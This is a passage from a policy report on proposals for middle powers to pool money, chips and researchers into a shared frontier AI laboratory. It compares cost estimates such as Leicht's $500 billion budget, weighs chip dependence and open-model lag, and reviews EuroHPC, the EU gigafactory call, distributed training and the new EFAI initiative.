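The projection also excludes the cost of serving users and of staff, although the plan for recruiting researchers depends on substantial salaries. It covers one successful training run but not the experiments, failures and repeat runs around it. Schlag estimated that Apertus used perhaps 10 million GPU-hours in all, including 6 million in the final run. As a rough guide, the same ratio would bring the total computing cost of a project with a $6.6 billion final run to about $11 billion. The ratio would probably be higher for a frontier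 laboratory, because it has to discover methods that a follower can read about.

These sums are modest by the standards of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February to expect capital spending of $175–185 billion that year, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026). At that rate it would spend $20.6 billion, the projected price of the leading cluster in 2028, in about six weeks. Much of Alphabet's spending is on machines that serve its users and cloud customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in spending on training. But a pooled laboratory would also need machines to serve its users, and the Blueprint's figures exclude those machines.

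In August 2025, Tan and colleagues wrote that speculative money had begun to move out of frontier training and that most private companies were abandoning pre-training, which they expected would make the market easier for a focused newcomer to enter. The number of companies that still pre-train large models may well have fallen, but those remaining are spending far more. Alphabet, for example, planned to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as it did in 2025.

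In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, the analyst Anton Leicht gave a much higher estimate for a pooled project, around $500 billion over four years. The estimates differ partly because Abecassis and colleagues price one run and one cluster, while Leicht prices a whole programme.

### Researchers, chips and bargaining power

Talent may matter as much as money. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. They believe a pooled project could attract them, and their main evidence is that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China.

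That count includes emigrants who may never return. It would also include a Russian at Stanford, even though Russia is very unlikely to be a member. The summary on the OECD's website goes further and lists "a majority of the world's top researchers" among the assets of countries outside the two leaders, though many of those researchers may work for American companies. The ranking is also a poor guide to the people a laboratory would need. Citations build up over a career, so it favours established scientists over the younger engineers who know how to keep tens of thousands of chips running for months. A more useful count would separate people who already work in likely member states from those who would have to move.

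A public laboratory with serious computing power might appeal to the many researchers who worry about secrecy and the pace of development inside private companies. Abecassis and colleagues are right that good intentions and high pay would not be enough without that computing power, so the project would need to secure it before recruiting.

The partnership's compute would depend on American chips, even though the main text advises it to avoid machines that are abroad or foreign-owned. A note adds that the gigafactory plan assumes members can keep buying these chips. Reducing this dependence would require a separate investment in chip-making, which the cost projection does not include. The table still gives the partnership full credit for protecting sovereignty.

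Members would still be safer than customers who reach a model over the internet. If the United States banned chip exports to the partnership, the chips already installed would normally keep working, and members could go on using their model. They could not train competitive successors, however, because each generation needs far more compute than the last. The harm would build over a year or two, which would leave time to negotiate. Tan and colleagues mention a worse possibility, that the chips could contain a "kill switch".

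The claim about bargaining power depends on how close the partnership gets to the leaders. Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence", but later say that only frontier-competitive capabilities would reduce members' exposure to dependency and weakness. These statements are compatible if the partnership comes second or third, with a model that the leaders' customers would consider using, but hard to reconcile if it ends up a year or more behind.

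In the weaker case, Abecassis and colleagues expect members to keep some useful results, such as returning researchers, better data and stronger local companies. These might justify part of the cost, but they would give an American negotiator little reason to make concessions. Abecassis and colleagues do not estimate the partnership's chance of reaching the frontier, and members would need that estimate to judge whether the bargaining benefit is worth the cost.

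### How the two proposals differ

| | Public AI company | Frontier partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A widely used product that serves the public | Frontier capability, independence and a say in international rules |
| Owner | National companies, laboratories and governments, in a form still to be decided | Member states, with an appointed management |
| First product | A shared service that runs existing open models | Frontier models, with no intermediate product specified |
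| Speed | A trial within three months, but no date for a frontier model | Urgent, but with no date for a first model |

Tan and colleagues would look for users before paying for expensive training, so members could stop early and lose little money if nobody used the service. But a popular service offering existing models is little evidence that members could build a better one. Abecassis and colleagues would aim for the frontier from the start, which fits their view that latecomers risk lasting strategic weakness. But governments would have to commit billions before they learned whether the members could work together.

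The proposals also differ on who may use the models. Taylor and Tan want the shared base models to be open and free for everyone. A country could then refuse to pay, wait for the release and adapt the model for its own citizens, as Singapore plans to do with Apertus. Open release is good for the world but gives a finance ministry little reason to join. Abecassis and colleagues assume, for illustration, that members would license the model, and they expect members' companies to get cheap, guaranteed access. Licensing gives governments a clearer return, but countries outside the partnership would depend on it much as its members now depend on the United States.

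Governments could combine the two by starting with the shared service and moving on to joint training if the service attracted users. But the trial would need $150,000 of computing, while a single leading training run in 2028 would need about 44,000 times as much. Apertus shows that a country of nine million people can pay for a model costing somewhere in between, but also that such a model would be far behind the frontier.

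## The 500-billion-dollar estimate for a pooled frontier laboratory

In *The Moonshot*, the analyst Anton Leicht (2026) estimates that a pooled frontier laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years. He wrote the essay days after the American order of June 2026, and he expects some readers to take it as a plan and others as proof that the plan could never work. He himself thinks no group of governments will pay for it, and he would rather allies negotiated guaranteed access to American models.

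The case for the project rests on two premises: that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that allies cannot rely on the United States to share them. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model at almost any price. Leicht has doubts about both, but he thinks the evidence for them is growing.

### The budget line by line

Leicht calls his figures informed guesses. He says he is not an expert on chips or data centres, that his numbers for them could be far off, and that he is reasonably confident only of the order of magnitude.

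| Item | Estimate | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Lower electricity bills, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, including compensation for shares they give up |
| Existing companies | $25 billion | The best teams and technology from roughly half the sector |
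| Interim compute | $25 billion | Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy | $13 billion | $3 billion for running costs and $10 billion for grids and power plants |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | American coding systems for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

Chips and data centres account for almost three-fifths of the total. Each chip would cost $92,000–100,000, including its share of the building. That is more than the large American companies pay, because the project would have to hire experienced builders and buy chips in a crowded market. An error in this estimate would change the total more than an error in any other. Halving the hardware cost would lower the total to about $355 billion, and doubling it would raise the total to almost $800 billion.

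The staff budget is generous even on Leicht's own assumptions. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but at those salaries they would cost only $3–4.8 billion over four years. Another 3,000 technical staff would average more than $3 million a year, since the project would have to match in cash what American companies pay partly in shares. He wants most of them to come from those companies because they would bring unpublished methods. Recruits may bring less of this knowledge as the companies divide their staff into closed teams and rely more on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as programming by themselves.

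The second-largest item is $80 billion for what Leicht describes as in effect a package of bribes, meant to keep voters and industries from turning against the project before it produces anything. None of this money would pay for building a model. Some governments might have spent part of it anyway, for example on cheaper electricity for factories, so the extra cost could be lower.

The $500 billion estimate also covers only the first four years, although Leicht expects subsidies to continue for the foreseeable future. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if all goes well, but that reaching the frontier would help for only about three months before rivals moved ahead. Members would then have to keep up and build a business selling the models, which he considers even harder.

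### Why the estimate is so much higher than the Blueprint's

The $500 billion total is about 24 times the $20.6 billion that the Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projects for the leading cluster in 2028. Chips and data centres account for about 14 times the cost of that cluster, and everything else for about ten times. Much of the gap arises because the Blueprint prices only one cluster, though it notes that leading laboratories may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht assumes that the pooled project would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory has scheduled in total. His estimate includes 3 million chips, about six times the number that the Blueprint expects from Europe's five planned gigafactories combined.

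They also disagree about what a laboratory has to pay for. Abecassis and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral as evidence that clever design can get a developer close to the frontier for less money. Leicht calls the low training costs quoted for DeepSeek's R1 wildly misleading, because they cover only the final run and leave out, for example, the chips for the AI agents that do much of a laboratory's programming. DeepSeek's record is compatible with both points, since it came close to the frontier without reaching it. Less money may be enough to stay some months behind, but Leicht is estimating the cost of a laboratory that matches the leaders.

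Spending by a single American laboratory gives a rough check on the estimate. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. The pooled project would spend an average of $125 billion a year, more than eight times as much. This comparison overstates the difference, because the rent is only one of Anthropic's costs and the project would own its machines. Their sources of funding differ more importantly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, more than four times that rent. The pooled project would have almost no customers at first, so treasuries would have to cover nearly all of its costs.

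The five American technology companies that Brookings tracks would spend $500 billion in less than nine months at their expected 2026 rate. Leicht considers this comparison unfair to his project because those companies need chips to serve billions of people and a new laboratory would not.

### Who would join and how they would run it

Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring researchers, money and parts of the chip supply chain, but he doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and still hope for good terms of their own. They could join later at a higher price. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand might cooperate from the outside. Other countries could buy a lower tier of guaranteed access than members have, without full votes.

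Any member might leave if Washington offered it a better deal, so Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back. In return they would own the company and could later sell part of it to private investors, much as the governments behind Airbus did. A member that left early would lose its stake.

The laboratory would copy the structure of a private frontier developer, with a small group of founders in charge. It could absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but Leicht would not build it around them, because he thinks their failure to reach the frontier would deter the best researchers. Each government would appoint a senior official, a "project czar", to pass political demands to the laboratory and explain its technical needs to ministers. Tan and colleagues would instead keep national laboratories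 and share only some stages of the work. Leicht's design is faster and simpler, but even though he would spread offices and data centres among the members, it gives a finance minister fewer domestic benefits to point to.

### The coercion shield

The project would need American permission to buy its chips. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government which restricted frontier models would let allies buy the chips to make their own. He told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that American chip sales to China are no reason to expect sales to allies. American officials worry that a ban would push China into making better chips itself, he said, whereas Europe would have no chips.

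Leicht's solution is what he calls a coercion shield. If Washington blocked the sales, members would withhold supplies that the American AI industry needs, such as raw materials and ASML's lithography machines, plus memory chips if South Korea had joined. The threat would also put pressure on Nvidia, which cannot make its products without these supplies. Nvidia likes having many customers, so Leicht hopes it would lobby for the project in Washington. Members would ask only for sales to continue, which is a smaller demand than a change in American domestic policy.

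The likely founders control less of the supply chain than this suggests. ASML is in the Netherlands, but the memory chips come from South Korea and many of the materials from Japan, and Leicht expects both countries to stay out. The first coalition would therefore depend mainly on ASML for leverage. American export rules can stop ASML from selling machines but cannot force it to deliver them, so a threat to withhold them would still be real.

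Carrying out the threat would hurt the members. ASML would lose sales, and its customers would have a strong reason to fund a substitute. The project's own chips would come from factories that use ASML's machines, so a long embargo would eventually reduce the supply it was meant to protect. The embargo would also work slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, while an American ban would stop deliveries to the project at once. The threat might work sooner if Nvidia feared for its growth. Leicht accepts the further drawback that members could not use the same leverage to win access to American models.

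Washington could also respond in areas unrelated to AI. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that it might impose tariffs, restrict intelligence sharing or put pressure on Europe over Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy would solve this problem. In *The Future's Not Set*, Guy Ward-Jackson, writing as guywj, argues that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in past negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because the United States could escalate over security, finance and trade.

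One company's experience does not show what a coalition could do, and Ward-Jackson points out that nobody has tried to use these assets together. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, also find leverage from chokepoints useful in almost every scenario, and most useful if AI advances quickly and the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives. The pooled project would also make most sense in that situation. But the EU, several of its members and Australia have joined Pax Silica, and the shield would be the kind of coercion by suppliers that the programme is meant to guard against.

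Leicht's best hope is that Americans won't take the project seriously until its chips are running. But the 3 million chips would arrive over four years, so members would still need American permission long after the project began to look credible. They would also need American coding agents at first, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing frontier models. The shield might deter a sudden ban early on, but it would probably be weakest later, when a successful project gave Washington more reason to stop it.

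### Whether a fast-follower would be enough

A cheaper plan is to build a fast-follower, a developer that aims to stay a few months behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues give four arguments against relying on open-weight models or following from behind:

- Licences can restrict important uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications.
- Security agencies will press developers not to publish the weights of dangerous models, so the gap between open and closed models will grow.
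- High training costs and low running costs favour a few large companies, whose lead will widen.
- Followers pay more over time, because the leaders earn the revenue for further development, weaker models make the whole economy less efficient, and the follower needs constant subsidies.

The argument about licences applies only to borrowed models, because members would write the licences for their own models. The prediction about security agencies had not come true for the leading Chinese models by December 2026, when a new version of Kimi appeared with open weights. The evidence on market power is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. But closed models took 96% of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's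 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If AI speeds up AI research, the argument about rising costs is the strongest of the four, because a laboratory with better coding agents would improve its models faster than its followers could improve theirs.

Leicht objects to the fast-follower strategy whether or not the United States shares its best models. If it closes them off, a follower cannot study them or train on their outputs, and having second-best models is little help in a world where economic and military strength depends on having the best. If the models remain available, a country can import them and save its money. He told 80,000 Hours that a follower which did all its own research would spend nearly as much as a frontier laboratory and be worse at it.

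He also doubts that Washington would welcome an allied follower that published its weights, because hostile states and terrorists would get each new capability a few months after it appeared, and American companies would have only those months to sell it without competition. The limit on sales matters because developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, according to a comment reproduced by Willison (2026).

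The dilemma is less convincing when access is uncertain. The public lost access to Fable for 19 days in June and then regained it. A government has to arrange a fallback before it knows how long the next interruption will last. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* argues that a country needs a model good enough to make a cut-off survivable, even if it is not the best in the world. The author is a technology investor who may gain from such spending, but the argument does not depend on that, because an adequate fallback reduces the damage that Washington can threaten.

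Leicht partly agrees. He would encourage fast-followers through ordinary economic policy, and his earlier essay *Import Imperatives* recommended combining home-grown models below the frontier with varied import deals. But he rejects a huge joint project that ends up as a fast-follower.

### How far behind the open models are

The value of a fallback depends partly on how far it lags behind the frontier. Epoch AI compares open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days an open model took to match an earlier frontier score. Mozilla, in a report covered by Tom's Hardware, used the length of task that a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch's.

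Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of hacking and cyber-defence, which The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a specialised version of Epoch's index for the same skills. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a testing centre in the American Commerce Department found a larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though The Decoder suspects the centre of having a political agenda.

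| Estimate, all from 2026 | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Benchmark scores on 3 December | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| American testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| British AI Security Institute | Cyber skills | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
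| Lee and Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Benchmarks may overstate how good open models are. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz notes that experienced observers used to discount Chinese models' results because developers had prepared the models for the tests. He found GLM 5.2 good enough for most of his own programming, though it needed more guidance, and put it five or six months behind Fable and Mythos.

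A lag of four to eight months is tolerable for many uses, but Barczentewicz warns that it could be decisive in cyber-security, military work and financial markets, where the other side may have the newer model. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a lag of a few months might not matter much in industrial research today if a new product takes two years to reach production. He expects the lag to matter more as companies automate research and manufacturing and each improvement arrives sooner.

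The fallback already exists for anyone with enough chips, but many governments and companies don't have them. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading closed model, a bigger gap than the four-month estimate implies. For a tiny fraction of $500 billion, several countries could share the machines needed to run a large open model in an emergency. Building their own follower would also give them a model that did not come from China and the assurance that someone would release the next version. Those advantages are worth something, but far less than having a capable model at all.

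### The replies to Leicht

Ward-Jackson calls the essay the best piece on sovereign AI but fears that it will encourage governments to do nothing. He proposes that middle powers first pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to American models. Success would save them $500 billion, and if the coalition fell apart, they would learn before spending that money that it could not have held together for the laboratory either. He also warns that AI may split into many specialised systems, in which case spending so much on one frontier laboratory would be a costly mistake.

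Ward-Jackson's order of steps makes sense, because both plans need the same political agreement and only one needs the money. But a coalition that had used its leverage to gain access might have little left to protect its chip supply later. Ward-Jackson and Keegan McBride had argued for a different middle course the month before. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), they say Europe needs "AI latency" rather than sovereignty. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power has the means to build a bomb but has not built one.

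In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks the access deals that Leicht prefers to his own project. Under these deals, Europe would host American data centres and give American laboratories a role in its industry in return for their models. She argues that the companies that control the models and compute would take most of the profit, and that Europe has to build its own technology. Her warning about profits applies to any access deal, but building that technology would cost just as much even if she is right.

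ECFR suggests that joint research into other approaches, such as AI for robots, could lead to breakthroughs that make frontier development cheaper. Leicht would include such research among a country's investments but calls it a long shot, partly because an American laboratory with more chips would probably find the new method first. Brookings would avoid the race by concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost.

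Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind and support the project if Washington blocked access deals, or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries, and if governments showed that they really wanted to build it. But waiting for this evidence would add to the cost, which he expects to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. He estimates that governments that began in December 2026 would need about $600 billion.

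## European Union pooling in practice: EuroHPC, the gigafactories and the EFAI laboratory

The European Union has pooled supercomputers since 2018, though on a far smaller scale than Leicht's laboratory would need. Governments buy them together through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating states, and divide the computing time. The EU is now choosing sites for gigafactories, much larger AI data centres that it wants to build with private investors. On 2 December 2026, seven member states announced a shared research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The supercomputers are in use, but the gigafactories and the laboratory are still plans.

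### How EuroHPC shares a machine

For each large machine, one or more states offer a site, the EU pays up to half of the cost, and the host states pay the rest. The EU and the host states divide the computing time according to what each paid. EuroHPC gives out the EU's share through open calls to applicants from all participating countries, and the host states distribute the remainder. Countries outside the EU can join, as Norway and Britain have done.

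The largest of these machines is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It has about 24,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. If every GPU ran continuously for a year, JUPITER would supply about 210 million GPU-hours, and the EU's half would be about 105 million.

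Germany alone paid the national share of JUPITER's cost, so LUMI, an older machine in Finland, is a better example of states pooling money. About ten countries split the part of LUMI's cost that the EU didn't pay, and each receives hours in proportion to its contribution. On a machine of JUPITER's size, a country that had paid 5% of the cost would get about 10.5 million GPU-hours a year. The final training run of the Swiss model Apertus took 6 million GPU-hours, so a country with a 5% share could repeat it in about seven months.

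Much of the newer money goes into AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with data and specialists who help people use it. According to Science|Business, the EU and its member states have committed €10 billion to upgrading existing supercomputers for AI and building new ones. Researchers, start-ups and other companies can use the factories to develop and train their own models. Italy runs one with Austria and Slovenia, for users in fields such as farming, health care and cyber-security. KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* reports that the network has 19 AI data centres, from Finland to Spain.

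JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That rank overstates Europe's position in AI computing, because the list measures speed on a scientific calculation and AI companies rarely enter their largest clusters. Colossus already had more than eight times as many chips as JUPITER in March 2025. Europe's second machine of JUPITER's class, the French Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, a year later than projected in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*

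EuroHPC is good evidence that European governments can buy expensive equipment together and agree on who uses it. But they divide the computing time among separate projects. A climate scientist, a physicist and a start-up may all have time on JUPITER in the same week. A large training run would need thousands of the same chips for months, so other users would have to wait. No EuroHPC member has had to accept that delay to train a common model.

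### The gigafactory call

The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. Each was to have around 100,000 chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction, according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). The plan at that point was a €20 billion fund and four sites. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, with potential sites in at least ten countries.

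The formal call followed in 2026, after an amendment to the law that governs EuroHPC. The Commission sent the proposed amendment to governments in July 2025, and ministers had it on their agenda that December, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that eighteen member states, including France and Germany, are taking part. The EU and national governments are offering up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money.

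Bidders could apply for a smaller or a larger project, each with two phases. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the EU grants in euros but describes the number of chips relative to Europe's most powerful AI factory. The chip numbers below are based on the assumption that this factory is JUPITER.

| | Smaller type (up to four projects) | Larger type (up to three projects) |
|---|---|---|
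| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| Chips per project, first phase | about 24,000 | about 48,000 |
| Chips per project, second phase | about 72,000 | about 96,000 |

Four projects at €500 million and three at €1 billion come to €5 billion, which member states have to match, making up the €10 billion. KSL reports that every gigafactory is to have at least 100,000 chips. Under the thresholds above, only the larger projects would come close to that number, and only in their second phase.

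If all seven projects went ahead and only just met the final thresholds, they would have about 576,000 chips between them, the same number as 24 JUPITERs. The planned €30 billion, or about $34 billion, works out at roughly $59,000 per chip, including its share of the building. Leicht allowed $92,000–100,000 per chip for a new laboratory. Unless the bidders get better prices or choose cheaper chips, private investors would have to put in considerably more than €20 billion.

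It isn't clear that they will put in even that much. Communications of the ACM tried to find out who would provide the €150 billion of private investment that the Commission was counting on for its wider AI plans. A spokeswoman for the group that had pledged the money, about 70 companies led by an American venture capital firm, said only that investors "stand ready" to provide it. Private companies were also meant to pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo, the same share as in the gigafactories, but talks with them collapsed. A gigafactory has a better chance of earning revenue, since computing time is scarce and nobody gives it away on this scale. But its owners would compete with American cloud companies, and KSL cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times what it costs in the United States and China.

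Applications closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Construction would start later that year, and ITPro reports that operations should begin within 18 months, so the first sites would probably open in 2028 or the first half of 2029. The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues had assumed that five gigafactories would be working by 2027. Twenty-one months passed between the announcement and the application deadline. At their recent growth rate, quarterly sales of AI computing power would grow about fivefold in that time.

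The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, according to The Decoder. All three companies are American, so the US government could still stop deliveries. According to ITPro, the hope is that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design AI processors, and eventually to make them in Europe. That would reduce dependence on American suppliers, but not in time for the first machines.

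The gigafactories also have no common model to train, unlike the Blueprint's partnership. Companies, universities and public authorities will use them for their own work, including running other developers' models. A pooled laboratory would be one customer among many unless governments reserved a large block of computing time for it, and the private owners would expect payment for that block.

### Whether scattered machines can train one model

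The EU's computers are spread across the continent, and political pressure will keep them dispersed. The gigafactory call allows a project to combine sites in several countries. A pooled laboratory might therefore want to train one model on many of these computers at once, which is difficult because they have to keep exchanging data.

Developers usually train a large model by running copies of it on many groups of chips. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates a correction for every parameter. The groups then average their corrections and apply the average to every copy. This keeps the copies identical, but the chips have to exchange a full set of corrections after each batch.

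Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters, and the correction to each parameter takes up two bytes. Each site then has to send the other 140 gigabytes per step, which takes about 11 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes 5 seconds, the chips spend more than two-thirds of their time waiting. Inside one building, the wait is short because many much faster links work in parallel.

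In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that requires far fewer exchanges. As in the federated learning that GENCI and Bristol are studying, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine only the changes. With DiLoCo, they combine them after perhaps 500 steps, by which time the copies have drifted apart. In the example, each site would calculate for about 42 minutes and then exchange data for 11 seconds, so it would spend less than half a percent of its time waiting.

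In the first tests, DiLoCo trained models across eight groups of chips about as well as ordinary training did, with 500 times less communication. The models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. In 2025, Google researchers found that the method still worked well for models of up to 10 billion parameters.

The largest published training runs over ordinary internet connections are still modest. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect used computers in many places to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers called it the largest run of its kind so far. Apertus is far behind the frontier, but its larger version, which is about the same size as Covenant-72B, was trained on 15 trillion tokens on one supercomputer,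 using almost fourteen times as much computation.

Large companies also train across several sites, with much faster connections. Google used more than one data centre for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. This suggests distance alone needn't prevent a frontier run if somebody pays for the links. But these companies own all the sites, use compatible machines and can assign them all to one job.

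Even with DiLoCo, Europe would still face several disadvantages. Model quality tends to fall as the number of sites grows, because each copy trains alone for longer stretches on a smaller part of the text. Every site also needs enough chips to train a full copy at a reasonable speed, so a dozen small clusters can't simply replace a big one. A machine that is slower than the others either delays them or has to do less work.

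JUPITER uses Nvidia chips, whereas Finland's next machine, LUMI-AI, will use AMD chips (Gerke 2026, *LUMI-AI*). Engineers would therefore also have to make the same training software behave alike on both. All the sites would have to free their chips in the same months, which is as much a political problem as a technical one when each machine already has its own national users.

Some work is easier to divide between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. Separate sites can generate and check these attempts with only occasional updates to the model, as in Prime Intellect's 2025 run. Research is also easy to divide, since a hundred medium-sized experiments can run without exchanging anything. Europe's scattered computers therefore suit a research laboratory better than a single attempt to train a frontier model.

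### From "CERN for AI" to the frontier initiative

European researchers were calling for a shared laboratory, a "CERN for AI", by 2018, before the present shortage of chips. At CERN, member states jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone. By July 2024 there were enough such plans for the Brussels think tank CEPS to review them. In *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), CEPS doubted that market forces alone would produce a fully European language model, and noted that largely North American companies, alongside French banks, had funded Mistral's latest investment round of €600 million.

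*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, turned the slogan in its title into a design for an institution. Leading researchers would work there on AI systems that people can trust, with first-rate computers and freedom to choose their research. The think tank presented the proposal as an answer to weaknesses that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had found in European technology, including scattered investment and too little venture capital.

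Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the phrase "CERN for AI" but used it for different things. She first called for a research body modelled on CERN, and the European Commission (2025) promised a European AI Research Council in which Europe could pool resources. In February 2025, she announced the gigafactory plan and also described it as "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison is weak, because CERN is a public laboratory with a common scientific programme, while the gigafactories will be data centres with private investors and many unrelated users.

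The EU then started several smaller programmes, including RAISE, a "virtual institute" for the use of AI in science, which it launched as a pilot in November 2025. European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) describes RAISE as a flagship of the EU's strategy. The institute has €107 million and works as a distributed network, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*.

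The Commission also ran the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the model will be openly available and cover all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it would show that Europe can match the best. But a model could meet the size requirement and still be years behind, since Meta released an open model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024.

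Germany is paying for teams from five countries on its own, without the negotiations that a joint laboratory needs. Its innovation agency, SPRIND, is holding a €125 million contest to create three European frontier laboratories, according to Kooperation International's *European Sovereignty in AI*. In July, SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams from Germany, Britain, Switzerland, France and Italy. Each can win up to €26.5 million, but ten awards of that size would cost more than twice the budget, so most of the teams will have to drop out.

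EFAI's most likely forerunner is the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations quotes their ambition to create the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". Its early research priorities were reinforcement learning, AI agents, AI for machines that act in the physical world, and world models, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. EFAI has the same non-profit form, some of the same research topics and a similar name, though without the word "frontier". If it is the same project, it arrived most of a year late, with five more governments behind it.

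| Programme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE | €107 million from the EU | A network for AI in science |
| SPRIND's contest | €125 million from Germany | New private laboratories that can compete within a decade |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | EU support for the EUROPA consortium | An open model in 24 languages |
| EFAI | €800 million of private commitments, with public computing time under study | A laboratory for new methods |

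Europe's attempts to pool AI research are now rather scattered, much like the investment Draghi complained about. Trying several approaches makes some sense when nobody knows which will work, but the programmes will compete for many of the same researchers and, in several cases, for the same computers.

### What the seven states launched

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started EFAI with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's official announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. The governments presented it at the Paris summit led by Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten.

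According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form in EU law for joint digital projects. The consortium will collect computing time from its members and from EU machines, and it will own the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Other states can join the consortium later. Each country still has to complete its own approval procedure.

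EFAI would have one management and one research staff, so its partners could not hide costs from each other as the early Airbus companies could. But governments will still be both owners and suppliers, because they will provide much of the computing time. A state that lends a tenth of the laboratory's chips may expect a tenth of the projects to go to its own universities, and the founders have published no rule on this.

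An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's director, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include the computer scientist Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, the Max Planck director Bernhard Schölkopf and the French physicist Marylou Gabrié. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also lists Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their countries.

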